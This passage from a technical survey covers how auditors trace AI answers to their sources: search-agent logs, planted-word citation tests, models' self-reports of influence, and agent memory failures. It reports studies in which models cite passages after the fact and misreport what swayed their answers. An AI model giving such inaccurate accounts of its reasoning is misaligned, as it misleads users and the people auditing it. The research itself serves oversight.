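Worledge and colleagues think that many applications need both support and contribution. Someone who maintains the documents needs both. Suppose the airline shortens a refund deadline from 90 days to 30 and updates its policy page. Before the change, an assistant that remembers "90 days" gives the right answer with a correct citation, and no support check can show that it will ignore the update. After the change, a good check would detect the contradiction, but the entailment model that missed the wrong years might not. The airline could find out in advance by putting "30 days" in a test copy of every page that mentions the deadline and asking the assistant again. This takes one new answer per question, which is too slow for every reply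 but practical for the most important rules.

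## Search agents and agent memory: retrieval steps written out in text

Ordinary RAG searches once, with the user's question. A *search agent* is a language model that writes its own queries, reads the results and decides whether to search again. It works much like a memory network making several hops, except that it must write out each computed key before searching for it.

### A computed key in writing

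Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained language models to follow this loop:

1. The model writes out some reasoning about the question.
2. If it needs information, it writes a query between two special markers.
3. A program detects the markers, runs the search and adds three passages to the text.
4. The model reasons about the passages, then searches again or gives its answer.

One question is about the birthplace of a singer identified only by a fragrance called Curious. The model searched for "Curious fragrance information" and got a passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and found the right answer, McComb, Mississippi. A model trained without a search engine mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

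"Britney Spears" has the same role here as "John" in the milk story, but a search agent's log contains the name and every passage the agent received. Each search is also close to a hard read, because the model receives nothing from the collection except the passages returned.

The log still doesn't separate lookup from inference. When the model wrote its second query, it could draw on the first set of passages, its own reasoning and its parametric knowledge, and the name could have come from any of them. The written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either. After finding the birthplace, the model ran a third search, for the location of McComb, Mississippi. Jin and colleagues describe this as the model verifying its answer, but the model had written that it still needed to find out which city and state "McComb, Mississippi" was, which looks more like confusion.

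Training does not reward the model for keeping an accurate record, because the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches a reference answer. For example, the model correctly gave the title of Weezer's debut album as "Weezer", but this counted as a failure because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album". The reward does improve accuracy. A trained model with 7 billion parameters averaged 43.1% on seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for ordinary RAG.

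### Evidence that works through later queries

An auditor could test whether the answer relied on the passage about the fragrance by deleting that passage from the finished log and asking the model to answer again. The answer would probably stay the same, because the second query and the passage about Spears's birthplace would still be in the log. This test misses the fragrance passage's indirect contribution, just as the sum of direct contributions did in the memory network. A fairer test would delete the passage when it first appears and let the agent continue from there. The agent might then never reach Spears, or it might find her some other way.

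*Bridge Evidence* (2026) studies this problem in an agent that can search Wikipedia up to four times. Each new query depends on all the agent's earlier reasoning and results, so the researchers intervene on the passages that a search returns. They conclude that static measures of a passage's usefulness don't predict its causal effect in a multi-step search.

Parametric knowledge can also enter through the queries. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares six agents on 830 questions. On 366 of these, some agents retrieved the necessary evidence and others didn't. Those that retrieved it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others only 2.2% of the time, so the agents could hardly ever answer these questions from memory alone. But according to the paper, the comparison can't distinguish skill at writing queries from the use of parametric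 knowledge in them. If an agent guessed Britney Spears from its weights, it could search for her name and the fragrance together and retrieve a page that confirmed the guess, and its log would contain good evidence for an idea that didn't come from the search.

### Planted words and moved citations

Search agents often cite sources for their answers, and researchers have tested whether training an agent to find correct answers also makes its citations more faithful. They used a test that Wallat and colleagues designed for ordinary RAG. In the original version, Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, answered questions from five passages and cited them. Wallat and colleagues then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it, and asked the question again. A stray phrase is not evidence, so they counted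 a citation of the altered passage as post-rationalisation.

When the phrase appeared again in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage in 57% of cases if the passage was relevant but previously uncited, in 55% if the model had already cited it for something else, and in 12% if the researchers had picked it at random.

Khan and Bhuyan point out that the test has no control. The model might have cited some of these passages without the planted words, so they measure

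attributable rate = P(cited | words planted) − P(cited | no words planted)

The second term depends on which passage receives the words:

- **A retrieved passage that the model didn't cite.** The control rate is zero. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.
- **A passage that the model cited for another sentence.** The control rate is 100% if any citation of the passage counts. In one model, planting the words gave rates of 79–90%, which look alarming but are lower than the control. When only citations for the same claim counted, the attributable rate was 11–20%.
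- **A passage swapped in from another question.** The control rate has to be measured, and it was only 0.2%.

The 55% that Wallat and colleagues reported comes from the second kind of passage, so it is unclear how much of that figure the planted words caused. Restricting the analysis to answers that repeated the phrase doesn't help, because Khan and Bhuyan found that 60–74% of answers repeated the phrase even when nobody had planted it.

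In one example, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Khan and Bhuyan ran the test on Search-R1 and two similar agents, ReSearch and R-Search. All three are based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows the attributable rates for retrieved passages that the model had not cited.

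| Questions | Original model (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's rate on them at about one citation in seven, although the combined figure, 145 of 1,123, is closer to one in eight. No agent was clearly better than the original model, and R-Search was significantly worse on RAGTruth. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

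One would expect this result, since the reward doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage. But the researchers switched off the agents' own searches and gave every model the same five passages. That made the comparison fair, but it put the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The experiment therefore doesn't show how faithfully these agents cite passages they have found themselves.

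The meaning of a moved citation is also unclear. Khan and Bhuyan treat it as post-rationalisation, but the model could equally have read Ledger's name in the right article both times and then cited the wrong one. The test shows that a few matching words can determine a citation, but unlike a substitution test, it doesn't show whether the answer came from memory. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage did contain the words. In the Joker example, the planted words were in a passage about the Joker, so the passage came close to supporting the answer.

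### Asking the model what it relied on

A developer could also ask the model which information it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how accurate such reports are. They gave models questions along with a piece of information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. Each model had to end its response with a line that either named the information it had relied on or said "none".

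To check this line, they asked the same question four more times without the information and counted how often the model still gave the answer it pointed to:

- The information is *influential* if the model gave that answer with the information and at most once in the four runs without it.
- It is *non-influential* if the model gave a different answer with the information, or gave that answer at least three times without it.
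- If the count is two and the model gave that answer with the information, the case isn't scored.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and suggests Sydney. If the model answers "Sydney" but never gives that answer without the suggestion, the suggestion was influential. If the user suggests Canberra and the model would have said "Canberra" anyway, the suggestion was non-influential, even though the answer matches it.

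An *omission* is a failure to name influential information, and a *false attribution* names information that was non-influential. The overall score combines the two error rates:

balanced accuracy = 1 − (omission rate + false-attribution rate) / 2

A model that always answers "none" scores 0.5, as does one that always names the information.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on user suggestions. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of the non-influential ones, so its reports were of little use for identifying which suggestions had mattered.

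### Training on counterfactual answers

Zhou and colleagues then used a method they call CREDIT to train four smaller models to report more accurately. A model answers questions that come with extra information, and the researchers use the removal test to label each piece. They correct the final line where necessary, leave the reasoning and answer unchanged, and train the model on the result. The table shows the effect on reports about user suggestions.

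| Model | Omissions before → after (%) | False attributions before → after (%) | Balanced accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100 → 14 | 1 → 14 | 0.49 → 0.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 → 6 | 21 → 14 | 0.80 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66 → 7 | 14 → 20 | 0.60 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56 → 19 | 19 → 12 | 0.62 → 0.85 |

Qwen3-8B scored 0.50 when trained on shuffled labels, so the improvement didn't come from learning the format. Training the same model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning didn't help users either. Those acknowledgments scored 0.74, but the final line stayed at 0.50.

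The scores in the table make the task look easier than it is. A rule that names the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it would score 0.76–0.89, because models rarely adopt a wrong suggestion unless it influenced them. But the rule is useless when the answer agrees with the suggestion, which is when a user most needs the report. On these answers alone, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.77 and Qwen3-14B's from 0.68 to 0.82.

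The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool output, and answers from another AI. The next table shows how far Qwen3-8B's improvement carried over to other kinds of information.

| Information | In CREDIT's training | Before training | Trained on suggestions only | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User suggestion | yes | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Tool output | yes | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
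| Another AI's answer | yes | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question | no | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| User's claim of expertise | no | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | no | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Training on suggestions alone made the reports on tool outputs worse, because the model learned to name either a suggestion or nothing. CREDIT improved two of the three unfamiliar kinds, but the improvement partly depended on wording. Paraphrasing the data attached to questions cut the gain from 0.24 to 0.04. But scores rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on longer passages from another benchmark, which argue for a wrong answer.

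A search agent usually has many passages to report on, and some may conflict. In prompts with two conflicting pieces of information, CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.64 to 0.75. But when another AI's answer was the influential piece, the trained Qwen models named it only 8–9% of the time. Zhou and colleagues still treat rerunning the model without each piece as the standard, and offer the model's own reports as an alternative that needs only one run.

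The paper doesn't claim that the models observe their own reasoning. A model might make fairly good reports by estimating whether it would have known the answer anyway. The mistakes fit this explanation, since both kinds of error were more common when the model's knowledge was uncertain.

The definition of influence depends on a deletion test, which is a more serious limitation for someone who maintains documents. An accurate report of "none" doesn't mean that editing the document would leave the answer unchanged. In the substitution test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B usually followed the edited passages even when it could already give the original number without them.

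### Notes that replace their sources

Many agents also keep notes between conversations to remember a user's preferences or avoid repeating failed experiments. The notes are ordinary text and easy to log, but a language model usually writes them. Like a slot in a neural memory that stores conclusions, a note can therefore contain a judgment instead of the evidence for it.

*CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that tests different ways of handling data. The agent tried rebalancing a dataset, and its score fell. Its memory recorded the fall correctly, but it also recorded the conclusion that rebalancing doesn't work in general. The agent read this conclusion before every later decision and never tried rebalancing again. Because CaliMem stores measurements and conclusions separately, an auditor can at least compare them.

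Garg, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MemFail*, built tests to find out where memory systems lose information. They distinguish four kinds of failure:

- In a *summary failure*, the system stores a fact without an important detail.
- In a *storage failure*, it doesn't store the fact properly, or fails to update an old one.
- In a *retrieval failure*, it stores the fact but doesn't find it when needed.
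- In a *reasoning failure*, the answering model has the right note but uses it badly.

In one test, the system read that a man called Thorne builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The notes it later retrieved mentioned that he builds automatons and keeps a chart of his motivation, but left out the threshold. When asked whether he would start building at 5 out of 10, the model answered "probably not" and added that he might tinker, but the correct answer was no. The retrieved notes would look relevant and accurate in a log, and an auditor would need the original text to find the missing condition.

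Another test uses chains of facts stored in separate conversations. In one example, Carlos loves rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. The model was asked what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he loves. The system retrieved the first fact and an irrelevant one about another person's scarves, and the model guessed wrong. The question doesn't mention banana bread, so a system that searches only once has to find the last fact without the key that the earlier facts supply, while a search agent could have searched again.

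Garg and colleagues tested four agent memory systems: Mem0, A-MEM, SimpleMem and StructMem. All four lost details when a condition was spread over several sentences. When facts formed a chain, the systems mainly failed at retrieval. Mem0 often failed to store details from long texts. StructMem, which links facts in a graph, did well on chains but badly when a question required several separate preferences, such as all the kinds of hat a user likes. Giving the systems a stronger language model generally didn't help.

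Keeping the original text solves only part of the problem. A comparison system that stored every conversation word for word couldn't make summary or storage errors, and it did best on facts with conditions. It did worst on chains and on questions about several preferences, because nothing linked the scattered facts.

A language model classified the failures, and its classifications matched people's in 358 of 364 cases. But this sample contained no reasoning failures, so it doesn't show whether the model can recognise them. The line between summary and storage failures is also unclear. In one example, the notes record that a pet called Pixel watches birds at the kitchen window, but not that it does so only there. The paper calls this a storage failure, although the lost condition should count as a summary failure under its own grading rules.

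Notes can also contain knowledge from a model's weights. In another example from the paper, a user states that fortune cookies come from Los Angeles, and the model later answers "San Francisco" without retrieving any note. Elsewhere, the model retrieves a note that fortune cookies come from San Francisco in response to a question about blood. The paper doesn't explain where this note came from. Its content probably came from a model's weights and not from the user, but in the memory it looks like any other evidence.

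### Tracing an error to a step

To trace a bad note, an auditor needs to know which messages it came from and what happened to it afterwards. A plain log lists events in order, but the step that damaged a note may have happened many conversations before the wrong answer. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds code to a memory system to record its work as a graph. Each node is either a piece of text, such as a message, note or prompt, or an operation, such as summarising or searching. Arrows connect each operation to the text it received and the text it produced.

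Suppose a system correctly saves a user's preference, then overwrites it by mistake, and later gives bad advice. The graph connects the advice to the retrieved note, that note to the faulty update, and the update to the correct note it replaced and the message that triggered it.

Deng and colleagues look for the *earliest decisive faulty operation*. Every operation that led to it must have worked correctly, and correcting its output must be enough to fix the answer, assuming that everything after it works perfectly. Because of this assumption, if a system drops a detail that its search would have missed anyway, the step that dropped it counts as the decisive fault, even though repairing that step alone wouldn't have helped. The researchers don't rerun the system to check, because that would be too expensive and later steps might still fail, so people judge which operation fits the definition.

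The researchers labelled 160 failures in four kinds of memory system. They then had GPT-5.4 look for the faulty operation in three ways: by reading the whole log at once, by following the graph from the relevant messages, or by searching the log for keywords.

| Faulty operation found (%) | Whole log | Following the graph | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-context memory | 0.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
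| RAG | 52.5 | 65.8 | 87.5 |
| Mem0 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 55.0 |
| EverMemOS | 17.5 | 7.5 | 35.0 |
| All systems | 18.8 | 38.1 | 46.3 |

Following the graph worked best for Mem0 and long-context memory, where errors more often happen when the system writes or updates its notes. Keyword search worked better for the other two systems, where many errors happen during retrieval or answering, and it also worked better overall. Even the best method found the right operation less than half the time.

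The graph method also uses the correct answer to find the relevant messages, and an auditor may not have that answer. When the researchers gave the method those messages directly and described how the system worked, its accuracy on the three systems other than long-context memory rose from 44% to 58%.

The results still showed patterns that developers could act on. Mem0 tended to keep general information about users and drop the details, as it did in *MemFail*. When updating a note, it also sometimes changed the date but not the content. EverMemOS rarely lost information when writing notes, but it made mistakes when an answer required counting or combining several of them.

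Deng and colleagues also tested whether the method was accurate enough to guide repairs, by using it to choose which of Mem0's instructions an automatic optimiser should rewrite. After three rounds, Mem0's score on questions about long conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without this guidance, the score fell to 44.7%. This is good evidence that the method often identified steps that mattered. It is weaker evidence about any single diagnosis, because rewriting an instruction affects every note that its step produces.
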